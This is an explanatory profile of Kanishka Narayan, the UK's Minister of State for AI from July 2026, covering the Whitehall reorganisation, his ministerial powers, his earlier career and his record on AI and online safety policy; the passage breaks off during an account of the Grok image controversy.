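# Kanishka Narayan, UK Minister for Artificial Intelligence: his political background and his brief from July 2026

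## The July 2026 appointment and what "attending Cabinet" means

Andy Burnham appointed Kanishka Narayan, a Labour politician, as the UK's Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence on 20 July 2026, Burnham's first day as prime minister. He also asked Narayan to attend Cabinet, the weekly meeting of the government's most senior ministers, which no AI minister had done before. Narayan holds the post jointly in the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates the rest of government, and the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST). In the same week, Burnham abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which had been in charge of AI policy since 2023 and where Narayan had been a junior minister.

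Narayan has been the MP for Vale of Glamorgan, in south Wales, since July 2024. He was born in Muzaffarpur, in the Indian state of Bihar, and moved to Wales with his family at the age of 12, according to NDTV. Before politics he worked in the civil service, at the investment bank Lazard and in venture capital. His official biography, *The Rt Hon Kanishka Narayan MP*, lists his earlier government post as Parliamentary Under-Secretary of State at DSIT, from 7 September 2025 until the day of his promotion.

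### The week of 20 July

Burnham took office on a Monday and named most of his senior ministers that day. The government published its list, *Ministerial Appointments* (2026), online that evening and kept adding to it until 23 July. Narayan's name came late, in the 11.10pm entry of LabourList's live log of the reshuffle, *Andy Burnham appoints cabinet* (2026).

On Tuesday 21 July, Narayan took the oath as a Privy Counsellor at a Privy Council meeting held by the King at St James's Palace. That afternoon Baroness Smith of Basildon, the Leader of the House of Lords, issued a written statement on Burnham's behalf about "machinery of government" changes, the official term for a prime minister's decisions to create, abolish or rename departments or to move work between them. *Antonia Romeo to lead new Office for the PM and Cabinet* (Markson, 2026) reported it the same day. A fuller official fact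 sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*, followed on 22 July. It abbreviated the new business department as DBIST until officials changed this to BIST on 27 July, so both forms are in circulation. On Friday 24 July a press release, *AI to power change at the heart of government*, announced that Narayan would lead a new AI Taskforce at the centre of government, with the former science minister Lord Vallance as its chair.

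Burnham took office on 20 July 2026, nearly three and a half years after Rishi Sunak's government created DSIT in February 2023. Some press accounts get these dates wrong. The Next Web's *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK's first cabinet-level AI minister* puts Burnham's arrival on 21 July and describes DSIT as less than two years old.

DSIT's work went to three places:

- The Cabinet Office took AI strategy, the adoption of AI across the public sector, and the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. Louise Haigh is the minister in charge. Within the Cabinet Office's orbit Burnham also set up an Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet (OPMC), which holds No 10, a Manchester counterpart called No 10 North, core Cabinet Office functions and the AI Taskforce.
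- BIST, the former Department for Business and Trade under a longer name, took science, innovation and support for emerging industries. Its head is Jonathan Reynolds.
- The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) took telecoms, online safety and the Government Digital Service, which builds and oversees digital public services. Lisa Nandy heads it.

Early reports tended to focus on one of the three. Enterprise Nation's *PM brings AI to cabinet as tech department merged with business* reported that DSIT was merging into BIST, while Global Government Forum's *New UK prime minister unveils plan to 'rewire government'* (2026) reported that most of its functions were going to DCMS. Neither account fully matches the fact sheet. The Institute for Government, a think tank that studies how Whitehall works, described a three-way split. A week after the reshuffle, its *Six things we learned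 from Andy Burnham's government formation* described the exact division of responsibilities between ministers as still unclear.

### Ministerial ranks

A Secretary of State is the senior minister who heads a department. The two ranks of junior minister are Minister of State and, below it, Parliamentary Under-Secretary of State. Narayan rose from Parliamentary Under-Secretary of State to Minister of State in July.

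The promotion matters more politically than legally. According to the Institute for Government's *Government ministers*, a guide to the ranks, ministers of state are politically senior to parliamentary secretaries but constitutionally similar, because the Secretary of State delegates responsibilities to both. Ministers of state often receive considerably more to do, but the Secretary of State decides how much. "Minister for Artificial Intelligence" is what Whitehall calls a courtesy title. It describes a junior minister's subject and signals that the prime minister cares about it, but confers no powers. Such titles came into use in the 1970s.

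The Ministerial and other Salaries Act 1975 also goes by rank, limiting how many ministers of each rank can draw a salary. The *Ministerial Salaries (Amendment) Act 2026* (2026) raised those limits on 29 April 2026, three months before Burnham took over. The government may now pay up to 22 Secretaries of State (previously 21), 54 Secretaries of State and Ministers of State together (previously 50), and 94 when parliamentary secretaries are added (previously 83). The limit for all paid ministers rose from 109 to 120, according to UK Parliament's *Ministerial Salaries (Amendment) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2026). If Narayan draws a salary as a Minister of State, he takes up one of the 54 places, and an invitation to Cabinet does not move him into the group of 22.

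### Attending Cabinet

A minister who attends Cabinet takes part in its meetings at the prime minister's invitation without being a member. In the official list of appointments, Narayan "will attend Cabinet", while Anneliese Midgley, the Chief Whip, "will be a member of Cabinet" and Bridget Phillipson remains "a full member" as Minister for Women and Equalities. The prime minister can make anyone he chooses a full member, including ministers who, like Midgley and Phillipson, do not run a large department.

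According to the Institute for Government's explainer *Cabinet*, attendees can speak in the discussion, but the Secretary of State who heads their department keeps formal responsibility for its decisions. Attendees sit farthest from the prime minister, and all except the Attorney General earn less than full members. Burnham's Cabinet has 22 full members and five attendees. Besides Narayan, the attendees are Matthew Pennycook, who covers housing and planning; Hamish Falconer, who handles relations with Europe and between the UK's own governments; Ellie Reeves, the Attorney General; and Emma Reynolds, the Chief Secretary to the Treasury, who oversees departmental spending.

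Reynolds and Reeves attend because, by long convention, holders of their offices do. The other three attend because Burnham wants their subjects discussed, and he or a later prime minister could withdraw the invitation without changing the post. Boris Johnson cut the number of junior ministers invited from ten in 2019 to four in 2020; Rishi Sunak ended with nine and Keir Starmer with five.

An attendee probably loses little in the meeting itself by not being a full member. Parallel Parliament's *Secretary of State* describes a Secretary of State as a voting member of Cabinet, which would suggest that attendees lack a vote, but Cabinet does not normally vote on decisions. According to the Institute for Government, the responsible minister introduces the item, others give their views, and the chair, usually the prime minister, sums up what the meeting has decided. A junior minister with a good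 argument and influence with the prime minister can affect that summing-up as much as a full member can. The prime minister may also authorise special advisers, the political appointees who work for senior ministers, for those who regularly attend. Other junior ministers do not normally get them.

The larger limit is on what Cabinet itself can do. UK government's *The Cabinet Manual* (2011), the official guide to the conventions of government, calls Cabinet "the ultimate arbiter of all government policy", and its decisions bind every minister, whether or not they were in the room. Yet Cabinet exists by convention. An old Cabinet Office handbook, the *Book of Precedents* (2011), puts it flatly: Cabinet has no statutory powers or functions. Once it has agreed something, an individual minister with the legal authority and the budget has to carry it out. (The Manual is itself due for replacement.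 Starmer (2026) told Parliament in June that it had become significantly out of date, and the Cabinet Secretary planned to publish a new edition in early 2027.)

Membership of the Privy Council is separate from Cabinet rank. The Council is an ancient body of advisers to the Crown, and its several hundred members generally keep the status for life, with the style "Right Honourable". The list of business from the Privy Council (2026) shows nine ministers joining on 21 July. Narayan, Falconer and Pennycook, who only attend Cabinet, joined alongside six full members, including Midgley, Miatta Fahnbulleh and Sir Chris Bryant. The Privy Council oath therefore does not distinguish the two groups, but the same document lists the new Secretaries of State, and not Narayan, as swearing or affirming a second time on taking up their offices.

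Much of the coverage called the post "cabinet-level", a phrase with no fixed meaning in British government. The law firm Akin Gump titled a note *First Cabinet-Level UK AI Minister* (2026), and ThePrint's *An Indian-origin man is UK's first AI minister* said that Burnham had elevated the portfolio to a Cabinet-level position. Northern Bridge's *Central government and the civil service*, a guide for researchers, describes ministers in Narayan's position as junior ministers "below Cabinet level" who may be invited to attend. Narayan was more careful in his own announcement, writing that the prime minister had asked him "to attend Cabinet as Minister for AI".

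### Who holds the powers and the money

Acts of Parliament that give the government a power, such as making regulations or paying grants, usually give it to "the Secretary of State" without naming a department. Under the Interpretation Act 1978, that phrase means any one of the Secretaries of State. In law they all hold a single office, but the reference entry *Secretary of state (United Kingdom)* explains that each uses only the powers in the portfolio the prime minister has allocated. This is partly why a prime minister can close a department in a day. For example, a power used by the technology secretary can pass to the business secretary within days, without any change to the Act that created it.

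When Parliament wants to give a power to an office other than Secretary of State, it has to name that office in the text. One schedule of *Consequential amendments*, for example, adds "or the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster" after "Secretary of State" in a provision of competition law. Haigh now holds that office. She is also First Secretary of State, a title that ranks her above the other Secretaries of State, and she took the oath among them, so she should be able to use powers given to either office. Narayan's title does not give him these powers.

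He can still do a great deal on behalf of the minister in charge of his department. The rules are in the *Ministerial Code* (2025), the prime minister's rulebook for ministers. Starmer issued the October 2025 edition. New prime ministers issue their own, and Penman (2026), the head of the senior civil servants' union, looked ahead to Burnham's in a letter to him titled *Ministerial Code*. Under the 2025 text, the minister in charge of a department is "solely accountable to Parliament" for the powers on which it runs. That minister may delegate authority to a Minister of State, who supervises the day-to-day administration of a defined range of subjects. If a junior minister and the department's top official disagree, the minister in charge decides between them, and if that fails, the matter goes to the prime minister and the Cabinet Secretary.

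The courts accept this kind of delegation. Under the Carltona doctrine, from a 1943 Court of Appeal ruling, a decision that an official or junior minister takes with authority counts as the Secretary of State's own, unless the law in question requires the Secretary of State to act in person. In 1973, for example, a Minister of State signed the order that detained Gerry Adams, later the leader of Sinn Féin, without trial in Northern Ireland. The Supreme Court held in 2020 that the Secretary of State should have considered the case personally, and quashed Adams's convictions for trying to escape.

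Authority over spending follows the same line, but also involves the permanent secretary, the department's most senior civil servant. The permanent secretary is normally also the Accounting Officer, and answers personally to the Commons Public Accounts Committee for whether spending is lawful, proper and good value. A minister can overrule the Accounting Officer's objections only by a written instruction, called a ministerial direction. The Code sets out this procedure for "a minister in charge of a department", which does not include a minister who only attends Cabinet.

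### A grant, step by step

Suppose Narayan wanted the government to pay £15 million to a British company that designs AI chips. Semiconductors and Sovereign AI, the programme that backs British AI firms, are both in the BIST half of his brief, so the money would come from BIST.

1. Narayan asks BIST officials to work up a proposal. They have to find room in a budget and a legal power to pay. A common one for aid to industry is section 8 of the Industrial Development Act 1982, which allows "the Secretary of State" to give financial assistance with the Treasury's consent.

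2. The permanent secretary considers the grant as Accounting Officer. If she or he thinks it improper or poor value, the objection goes down in writing, and the payment can proceed only if Reynolds gives a written instruction. The papers then go to the Comptroller and Auditor General, who heads the National Audit Office, so that the Public Accounts Committee can see that a minister overruled the advice.

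3. BIST works out whether other ministers must agree. A grant that lies wholly within one minister's responsibility and raises no major question of policy needs no collective decision. If it does raise one, or if another department objects, the usual route is a "write-round": a letter to the members of the relevant Cabinet committee asking for their agreement. Most such business never reaches a meeting. Only if the dispute went all the way to full Cabinet would Narayan's seat there come into play.

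4. Reynolds approves the grant. Alternatively he may already have delegated decisions of this size to Narayan, who then approves it on Reynolds's authority.

5. An official signs the agreement with the company and BIST pays. If the company fails and MPs want to know why, Narayan may well be the minister who takes the questions in the Commons, but Reynolds carries the final responsibility.

A regulation would follow much the same route up to the fourth step, after which Narayan could sign the legal text himself. Junior ministers often sign regulations, with their name, rank and department at the end, and the regulations take effect as the act of the Secretary of State. The government would then lay the regulation before Parliament, which would either have to approve it or have a period in which to reject it, depending on the parent Act. If the power belonged to Nandy's portfolio, her department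 would have to agree to the regulation and sign it, even if it mainly concerned AI.

### One minister, two departments

A joint minister holds posts in two or more departments and answers to the head of each for that department's work. In the Cabinet Office, Narayan answers to Haigh on subjects including AI strategy, the AI Security Institute and the public sector's own use of AI. In BIST, he answers to Reynolds, and his brief there is more industrial. It covers data infrastructure, computing for researchers, chips, robotics, AI Growth Zones (areas the government has chosen for data centres) and the adoption of AI across the economy. He can receive only one salary for the two posts. He cannot move money between the departments on his own authority, because each has its own budget and Accounting Officer.

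The arrangement is fairly common, with 11 joint ministers counted by the Institute for Government in March 2026. Former joint ministers disagree about its merits. Jo Swinson, who held the equalities brief across two departments, said it helped in "preventing the silo mentality". Damian Green, who worked in the Home Office and the Ministry of Justice during the 2010–15 coalition, remembered trying to serve "two bosses who may well have two different agendas". Sam Gyimah, a joint minister in the Cabinet Office and the Department for Education in the same government, called his two briefs incompatible.

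Narayan's briefs fit together better than Gyimah's, since both are about AI, but they also overlap. The official list puts "AI policy" under BIST and "AI Strategy" under the Cabinet Office, and the boundary between them is hard to see. If Haigh and Reynolds disagreed about, for example, whether scarce computing power should go first to public services or to British companies, Narayan would be the responsible junior minister on both sides. He could broker a deal that two separate ministers might not reach, but he could not impose one. Under the Code, departments should exhaust other means of settling a difference before taking it to Cabinet, and unresolved disputes about ministerial responsibilities go to the prime minister through the Cabinet Secretary.

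The Taskforce adds another line of reporting because its chair, Vallance, answers directly to Burnham. According to Beyond the Vote's *Letter to the Secretary of State relating to recent changes* (2026), the chair of the Commons Business and Trade Committee wrote to Reynolds on 22 July, soon after the changes, urgently requesting details of his department's remit, the budgets moving into it and the portfolio of each of its ministers.

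## Narayan's life and career before he became a minister

Narayan worked in his twenties as a civil servant in the Cabinet Office, where half of his present post is based. After a spell in banking and venture capital, he entered Parliament at 34 and became a minister 14 months later.

### Muzaffarpur, Cardiff and Eton

Narayan was born in Muzaffarpur on 30 November 1989. In an interview with the news agency ANI from 3 December 2026 (webindia123, *UK AI Minister Kanishka Narayan says childhood in India helped him understand*), he remembers climbing guava trees there and calls the local mangoes and lychees "simply unbeatable". He also says he may have picked up "a little bit of politics from India". That sounds like a pleasantry, since he left at 12, and his accounts of Cardiff explain more about his politics.

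The family came to south Wales in 2002. In his first speech as an MP, Narayan thanked the area for offering his parents a minimum wage and a night shift (Durrant, 2024, *Wales's first MP from ethnic minority background shares ambition*). They lived in a one-bedroom home off City Road in Cardiff, where he slept on the floor. The family took no holidays, so the two sons spent weekends at Barry Island, a seaside resort in the constituency he now represents.

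Narayan spent a year at Cathays High School, a state school in Cardiff, and then won a full scholarship to the boarding school Eton. *Ex-VC and Labour MP Kanishka Narayan* (Coulter, 2025), an interview for the technology news site Sifted, reports that he had read in India that Prince Harry went to Eton and assumed it must be good. When he needed a teacher's signature for his application, the teacher was busy breaking up a fight. At Eton, he struggled to understand some teachers' accents, and he worked shifts at a Cardiff kebab shop in the holidays while his friends went skiing. He told Coulter that he came away without resentment, because moving between Eton and his family's life in Cardiff had helped him understand Britain. He is the only Labour MP elected since 2005 who went to Eton.

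Narayan says he joined the Labour Party at 18. He studied philosophy, politics and economics at Balliol College, Oxford. According to Transformer's *Britain’s new AI minister actually ‘gets’ AI*, his contemporaries there included the journalist Stephen Bush; Yuan Yang, now also a Labour MP; and Mike Webb, an economist who later worked at the AI company DeepMind.

### Civil servant, 2012 to 2016

Narayan started his first government job in 2012, as an economist on a cross-government review of open data, which is public-sector data published for anyone to reuse. From 2013 he advised on domestic policy in the Cabinet Office, during David Cameron's coalition government, and in 2015 he moved to the environment department under Liz Truss. Centre for Cities' *Kanishka Narayan* gives his titles as Senior Adviser and then Expert Adviser (Strategic Priorities) to the Environment Secretary.

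Narayan held those titles as an ordinary civil servant. They are easy to confuse with "special adviser", which is a political appointment. He could belong to the Labour Party, but he had to serve Conservative and Liberal Democrat ministers impartially. When Coulter later asked him about working for Truss, he declined to answer, saying that officials are "trained quite well not to talk" about their time in service.

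He has spoken more freely about how government works. He told Coulter that he had spent five years on how to improve public services, whether by devolving power and money, using technology, financing services differently or changing how a department is run, though his dated jobs add up to about four years. He called public sector reform "my first and enduring professional love". Transformer quotes him describing the coalition years as a "tumultuous time" that had shown him the state's flaws as well as its "patchy instances of genius". This part of his career probably bears most directly on the Cabinet Office half of his brief, which includes getting departments to use AI, because he had seen while working under ministers how hard it is to change the way departments work.

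Narayan says he cleared his desk at 9am, just after Cameron had resigned over the Brexit referendum, which puts his departure on 24 June 2016. When a colleague said it was sad to see him leave public service, he replied that he was definitely coming back.

### Banking, venture capital and Labour policy

Archie Norman, the chair of Lazard, recruited Narayan to the bank, which advises companies and governments on mergers and on raising money. Norman had been an MP while chairing a FTSE 100 company. Narayan told Coulter that he had thought of the City of London as "a slightly dirty, morally questionable place", but found people there working on large questions for boards, start-ups and governments. As a senior associate, he advised on takeovers of financial technology companies and on fundraising by start-ups.

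After three years he decided that technology would shape the next ten years more than finance would, and left to take an MBA at Stanford University. He worked on the side for Atomico, a large European venture capital firm. Such firms buy stakes in young companies, expecting most to disappoint and a few to grow enormously.

He then joined Clocktower Ventures, a fintech investor in California, and launched and ran its European business. According to The Org's *Kanishka Narayan*, he found deals across Europe, investigated the companies and completed the investments. Clocktower's holdings in the region included Carmoola, which finances car purchases; Gaia, which insures fertility treatment; and Melio, a platform for payments between businesses. He called Clocktower "a very small team" with a low-key presence in Britain.

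Narayan's start date at Clocktower is uncertain. He told Coulter that he was there for about two years before he became a Labour candidate, which happened in early 2023. Dods Political Intelligence's *Kanishka Narayan* instead places the two years immediately before he entered Parliament. His own account is more reliable, and it suggests that he started in early 2021.

Separately, he worked part-time as head of technology policy for Labour's frontbench, advising shadow ministers, the opposition MPs who each follow a government department. Coulter dates this role to before Clocktower, while Transformer and Dods Political Intelligence report that the two overlapped. He also consulted for Labour Together, a think tank close to Keir Starmer's party leadership.

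| Dates | Post | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | Economist, open data review | Civil service |
| 2013–15 | Senior Adviser, Cabinet Office | Civil service |
| 2015–16 | Expert Adviser to the Environment Secretary | Civil service |
| 2016–19 | Lazard | Private sector |
| From 2019 | Stanford MBA, with work for Atomico | Study and private sector |
| From about 2021 | Principal, Clocktower Ventures | Private sector |
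| Early 2020s, part-time | Head of technology policy, Labour frontbench | Party |
| Before July 2024 | Consultant, Labour Together | Party-aligned think tank |

### Winning the Vale of Glamorgan

Labour selected Narayan in early 2023, and a couple of weeks later he moved from Cardiff to the waterfront in Barry. The constituency lies along the coast west of Cardiff. Barry, a former coal port, tends to vote Labour, while Cowbridge and many of the villages tend to vote Conservative. The constituency has gone to the party that won the most seats nationally at every general election since it was created in 1983.

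His main opponent was Alun Cairns, the Conservative MP since 2010 and a former Secretary of State for Wales. Narayan received 17,740 votes (38.7%), according to UK Parliament's *Kanishka Narayan Elections won*. Cairns received 13,524 (29.5%), giving Narayan a majority of 4,216, or 9.2% of the votes cast. Polls had given Narayan about a 90% chance of winning, but he told Coulter that months of meeting undecided voters had made him fear Labour would "sweep to power" without him.

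Narayan won mainly because the Conservative vote collapsed. Labour's share fell by 5.2 points from its estimated 2019 level on the same boundaries, while the Conservative share fell by 19.6 points. Reform UK, which had not contested the seat in 2019, took 15.2%. The Conservatives and Reform together won more votes than he did, so the seat is far from safe. Eastern Eye's *Kanishka Narayan* (2026) ranks him among the brighter MPs of the 2024 intake but notes his small majority.

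Narayan was the first MP from an ethnic minority to represent a Welsh constituency. Vaughan Gething, a Black politician born in Zambia, was already in the Welsh parliament and was First Minister of Wales at the time of the election.

### Backbencher and parliamentary aide

Narayan gave his maiden speech on 17 October 2024, in a debate on the government's International Investment Summit. The full text is in Parallel Parliament's *Women’s Changed State Pension Age* (2025), which collects several of his early contributions under the title of the latest. He said his "twin ambitions" for the Vale were prosperity and dignity. He said that while volunteering to deliver medicines he had learned that a pharmacist in Barry was issuing several times as many painkillers per patient as in Cardiff. He also described farming families under pressure from weather and disease, and hoped that the closed power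 station at Aberthaw would become a centre for green energy.

On technology, he argued that no working-age person in Britain had seen a start-up grow into one of the ten largest companies on the London stock market, whereas eight of the American top ten had done so. He also said he had spent "the last decade on the frontline of investment", backing inventors of AI, data and software. This overstated his time as an investor, since he had left the civil service only eight years earlier and spent three of those years advising companies at Lazard.

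His other early contributions were mostly about local issues. In December 2024 he asked Liz Kendall, then Work and Pensions Secretary and later his boss at DSIT, about people in Barry who were too ill to work. She replied that almost one in four people in the Vale was economically inactive, neither working nor looking for work, a higher rate than in Wales as a whole. Westminster Brief's *Kanishka Narayan* records that in May 2025 he asked about supply chains for the chemicals industry, which employs people at a Dow site in his constituency. Beyond the Vote's *Speeches by Narayan* records that in June he pressed for a railway station at St Athan.

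During this period he was also parliamentary private secretary (PPS) to Steve Reed, the Environment Secretary, an unpaid role in which an MP acts as a minister's link to other MPs. A PPS is neither a minister nor an official, though Coulter described Narayan as back in the environment department as "a government official". UK Parliament lists no government post for him before 7 September 2025, so his ten months as Minister for AI and Online Safety are his only ministerial experience before his present job. He began attending Cabinet just over two years after his election.

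Narayan's role as a parliamentary private secretary also limits what his votes reveal about his views, because an aide in that position must vote with the government or give up the role. On 31 March 2025, for example, he supported a bill to abolish the Institute for Apprenticeships and Technical Education and move its functions into government. Parallel Parliament's *Kanishka Narayan Alert Sample* (2025) records 295 Labour MPs voting for it in that division and none against.

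### All Hands on Tech

His main project as a backbencher was a constituency scheme called All Hands on Tech, which he launched on 21 March 2025. He promised 1,000 new jobs in technology, digital work and innovation in the Vale by 2030. The scheme was to offer internships for state school pupils, mentoring for founders and training for small businesses.

By August 2025, Coulter reported, more than 50 companies had promised internships, including Amazon, the investment firm Dawn Capital and Synthesia, a London company that makes AI-generated video. The internships are some progress towards the 1,000 jobs but do not count among them. Narayan reckoned that creating those jobs could add "a couple of percentage points in the labour market". His estimate is reasonable, since 1,000 jobs would equal about 1.3% of the seat's 74,374 registered voters and a larger share of the people in work. He thought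 this would have far more effect than "any number of regulatory things" he could attempt.

The scheme followed from his broader view of the technology industry. He told Transformer that the productivity gains from the last wave of software had gone to places such as London and Silicon Valley, and that the next wave had to be "much more widely shared". AI also needs land and electricity, which other regions have. He therefore backed AI Growth Zones and called for one in the Vale. He also wrote a small program, KanishkaKloud, that let constituents see which words their MPs used most in Parliament.

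Both projects went offline after he became a minister in September 2025, while DSIT officials checked them for conflicts of interest. All Hands on Tech clearly needed checking, because an AI minister would be asking Amazon and Synthesia, companies that his policies affect, to help his own constituency.

### Investment background and registered interests

People in the industry generally welcomed his background. Leo Ringer of the investment firm Form Ventures told Transformer that Narayan had understood his brief "from day one", and Ed Bithell of the chip start-up Fractile said that "he really gets AI". After the July 2026 promotion, *Kanishka Narayan named UK's first cabinet-level AI minister* (Dharampal-Hornby and Pratty, 2026) reported that he was popular in much of the technology world and quoted Matt Clifford, a former government adviser on AI, praising his "energy and clarity". These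 are informed judgements, but investors and chip companies have an obvious interest in staying on good terms with the minister responsible for AI.

He knows how start-ups raise money and what investors look for, which is useful to a minister whose brief includes Sovereign AI. But the Clocktower investments named above were in financial services, and his degrees are in philosophy, politics and economics and in business. The law firm Akin Gump wrongly called him a "Professor of AI and Public Policy". His official biography mentions no professorship, and the Independent Adviser on Ministerial Standards' *List of Ministers' Interests* (2026) includes no academic post among his previous jobs. His connection with Stanford was as a student.

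That list, from July 2026 and the last before his promotion, is the main public evidence on whether his investing career left him with a conflict of interest. It includes no financial interests. It lists Clocktower, Atomico, Lazard and Labour Together as former employers or clients, and All Hands on Tech as a constituency interest. It also records that a family member is a senior NHS doctor who helps to manage clinical information, a field in which the government wants to use more AI. The other entries are three trade union memberships and his roles as patron of the Cowbridge Male Voice Choir and a vice-president of the Vale Cricket Club.

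The absence of shareholdings is only partly reassuring, because the lists leave out anything a minister has disposed of, including before taking office, under the rules on the Independent Adviser on Ministerial Standards' *List of Ministers' Interests* (2011), the standing web page for the series. If Narayan once had a share in Clocktower's profits and gave it up, the list would not show it.

MPs also declare donations, outside earnings and larger shareholdings in a separate Commons register. Consolidate's *Kanishka Narayan* counts £79,500 in donations and no outside earnings in his entries. About £55,500 of that came before or around the 2024 election. The largest gift was £20,000 from Kirsten Westlake in September 2023, according to Parallel Parliament's *Kanishka Narayan Financial Disclosures*. Gary Lubner, a prominent Labour donor, gave £7,500 through the party. The Progressive Policy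 Institute, a think tank in Washington, paid £7,856 for a study trip to the United States in January 2024. India Legal Services gave £4,000 in August 2025, a month before he joined the government. The most recent donations in Consolidate's total are two of £10,000 each from Mundev Wouhra, registered in January and March 2026, when Narayan was already a minister.

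## Minister for AI and Online Safety, September 2025 to July 2026

Keir Starmer appointed Narayan to DSIT on 7 September 2025, in the reshuffle that also made Liz Kendall technology secretary in place of Peter Kyle. The legal powers behind most of his work belonged to Kendall. The official page for his post, *Parliamentary Under-Secretary of State (Minister for AI and Online Safety)*, lists six responsibilities:

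- **AI Opportunities:** carrying out the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the government's January 2025 programme for building computing capacity and spreading the use of AI.
- **AI Security Institute:** oversight of the government's model-testing body.
- **Intellectual Property Office:** the agency that grants patents, registers trade marks and advises ministers on copyright.
- **Semiconductors:** policy on Britain's chip industry, including its chip designers.
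- **Tech for Growth:** a loose label that in practice meant helping technology companies to start, raise money and expand.
- **Online Safety:** the Online Safety Act 2023, which obliges internet platforms to tackle illegal content and protect children, and which the regulator Ofcom enforces.

Dharampal-Hornby and Pratty reported that some people thought this was too much for one junior minister. His workload in Parliament supports that view. In early 2026 he took a cyber security bill through its Commons committee, and on 23 March he asked MPs to authorise up to £570 million for large life sciences investments. The next day he issued a statement about switching off 2G phone networks, according to Parallel Parliament's *Mobile and Fixed Telecoms Modernisation Charters and Protocols* (2026), a collection of his contributions. None of this is among the six items. DSIT's ministers for science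 and for the digital economy both sat in the Lords, so someone else had to speak for their subjects in the Commons.

Narayan's responsibilities were also in tension. He was seeking investment from large American technology companies, which had committed £31 billion to the UK in autumn 2025, while helping to police some of the platforms they own.

### His record on AI

On 26 January 2026 the government announced £36 million to make DAWN, a supercomputer at the University of Cambridge, six times more powerful. DAWN is part of the AI Research Resource, which gives British researchers and small companies free computing time. Narayan said that promising researchers and start-ups had lacked the computing power they needed (UKTN, 2026). The funding was part of a commitment of more than £2 billion, which included over £1 billion to expand the Resource at least twentyfold by 2030 and up to £750 million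 for a national supercomputer in Edinburgh (DSIT, 2026).

Narayan announced this money for a programme he had inherited. Rishi Sunak's government began the Resource in 2023 with machines in Cambridge and Bristol, according to its press release *Technology Secretary announces investment boost*. The present government set out its plans for expansion in the Compute Roadmap, which *Engines of AI primed to accelerate new breakthroughs* announced in July 2025, two months before Narayan became a minister. He also shared the announcements with other ministers. James Frith was the minister at Cambridge's launch of Zenith, an AI supercomputer that DSIT helped to fund, according to the University of Cambridge.

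Work on AI Growth Zones had also begun before he became minister. In March 2026 he told MPs that he had focused on bringing data centres to areas with an industrial past, including the north-east of England, a former Ford plant in south Wales and the old steel communities of Lanarkshire. He said the Lanarkshire project came with half a billion pounds of community investment.

He has a better claim to a part in the government's £100 million promise to British chip companies. Under this "advance market commitment", the government agrees to buy a product that does not yet exist if it meets a set performance standard. A start-up can then show investors that it has a likely customer. The promise dates from the November 2025 Budget, when semiconductors were in his brief. He told MPs that he spent "a lot of my time" on inference chips, which run AI models after training. But the Chancellor is responsible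 for the Budget, and Narayan's statements to MPs do not establish whose idea the promise was. Ed Bithell of Fractile had praised him. Narayan named Fractile and Olix as British strengths in inference chips, so both companies could benefit from the promise.

Narayan also spoke for the Sovereign AI unit as it was being set up. On 10 March 2026 he gave MPs its first four priorities: new kinds of computing hardware, new designs for AI models, AI for science, and "embodied" AI, which controls machines such as robots and cars. He said the unit had already invested £8 million in OpenBind, a consortium that uses AI to look for drugs, and £5 million in Encode, a fellowship for scientists working with AI.

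Dods Political Intelligence credits him with helping to deliver three more measures:

- funding for university-led AI laboratories
- support for open-source developers, who publish their software for others to reuse, and for British AI companies
- a new apprenticeship in AI and automation

Dods gives no dates or sums for these. It adds that many of his measures came from the government's broader AI strategy and not from him personally, which fits the history of the computing programme. He mostly advanced existing plans and explained them. He told MPs that the government had delivered 75% of the AI Opportunities Action Plan by May 2026. That figure covers the period since January 2025, including eight months when he was not a minister.

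Narayan had more detailed work to do on the cyber security bill, which extends security duties to more of the companies that essential services depend on, brings data centres within the rules, and lets the Secretary of State direct a regulated company to act against a threat to national security. The Conservatives wanted a register of hostile foreign powers and a report on the risks they posed. Narayan replied that ministers would take advice from the intelligence agency GCHQ anyway before using the new powers, and that the report would give attackers a list of weaknesses to exploit. The bill had not become law by late May, when MPs were asking whether the government would amend it to deal with AI systems that find software vulnerabilities.

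### Cyberflashing, self-harm and chatbots

His first substantial piece of online safety legislation was a set of regulations that made cyberflashing (sending someone an unsolicited sexual image) and encouraging or assisting serious self-harm "priority offences" under the Online Safety Act. Both were already crimes, and platforms already had general duties to deal with illegal content. For priority offences, the Act also requires platforms to assess the risk of each one specifically and take steps to stop users from encountering it. Ofcom can fine a company that fails in these duties up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

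Kendall had announced the change on cyberflashing, according to the law firm Katten's note *‘What is illegal offline, must be illegal online’*. A note from another firm, Bristows' *Cyberflashing is a Priority (offence)*, dates the announcement to 29 September 2025. The government put the draft regulations before Parliament on 21 October, according to UK Parliament's *The Online Safety Act 2023 (Priority Offences) (Amendment) Regulations 2025* (2025). Narayan presented them to a committee of MPs on 18 November. He estimated that 530,000 people aged 18 to 24 had experienced cyberflashing and 450,000 had seen content encouraging self-harm. The Conservatives and Liberal Democrats supported the regulations, and the committee approved them without a vote.

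They came into force on 8 January 2026, according to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*. Narayan had told the committee that the duties would take full effect only once Ofcom had updated its codes of practice. Ofcom published its *Statement* (2026), which sets out changes to its regulatory documents and guidance, on 25 June.

Parallel Parliament's *Draft Online Safety Act 2023 (Priority Offences) (Amendment) Regulations 2025* (2025) shows that the committee's hardest questions were about AI chatbots. Ben Spencer, for the Conservatives, asked whether the Act covered a chatbot that encouraged a user to self-harm. Narayan answered that it covered chatbots that let users share content with one another and those that search the live internet. He insisted there was "no lack of clarity" for providers, but conceded there might be gaps and said Kendall had commissioned further work on them.

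Providers could perhaps tell whether the Act applied to them, but that did little to help users of chatbots it did not cover. In January Kendall told MPs that her officials had found gaps and that she wanted to close them. Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety* calls this a "legal loophole" and notes that Ofcom had confirmed that some chatbots fell outside the Act. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 gave ministers the power to extend the Act to them. Narayan cited that power in May when an MP asked him how the government was making AI companies behave responsibly.

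### Grok and AI-made intimate images

In January 2026 users of X, Elon Musk's social network, were creating sexualised images of real women and children with its AI tool, Grok, and sharing them. The Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds child abuse material online, reported criminal images of children as young as 11. X limited image creation to paying subscribers. Kendall told the Commons on 12 January that this restriction was "insulting to victims", according to Westminster Brief's *Social Media* (2026), a transcript of the debate.

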